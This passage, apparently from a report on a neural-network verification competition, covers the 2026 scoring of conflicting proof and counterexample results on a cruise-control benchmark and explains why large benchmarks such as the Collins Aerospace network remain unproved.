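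Scoring doesn't always penalize conflicting results. On a new cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN must have disagreed with each of the other two on at least one instance, but none of the three lost points. This can happen because, under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that violates the property only within the tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count against another tool's proof.

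### What has not moved

The closed-loop competition has used the same 12 benchmarks since 2024, and the docking controller, the largest of them with known layer sizes, is still unsolved. In perception, the solved benchmarks use reduced networks, such as the tiny transformers and the shrunken YOLO detector.

The Collins Aerospace network is the exception, with a full-size input of 1.2 million values. α,β-CROWN falsified all six of its properties each year from 2024 to 2026. Because none of the properties was true, the benchmark has never tested whether a tool can complete a proof at that size. The estimated memory needed for the bounds suggests that a proof is out of reach for now, but this is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be.
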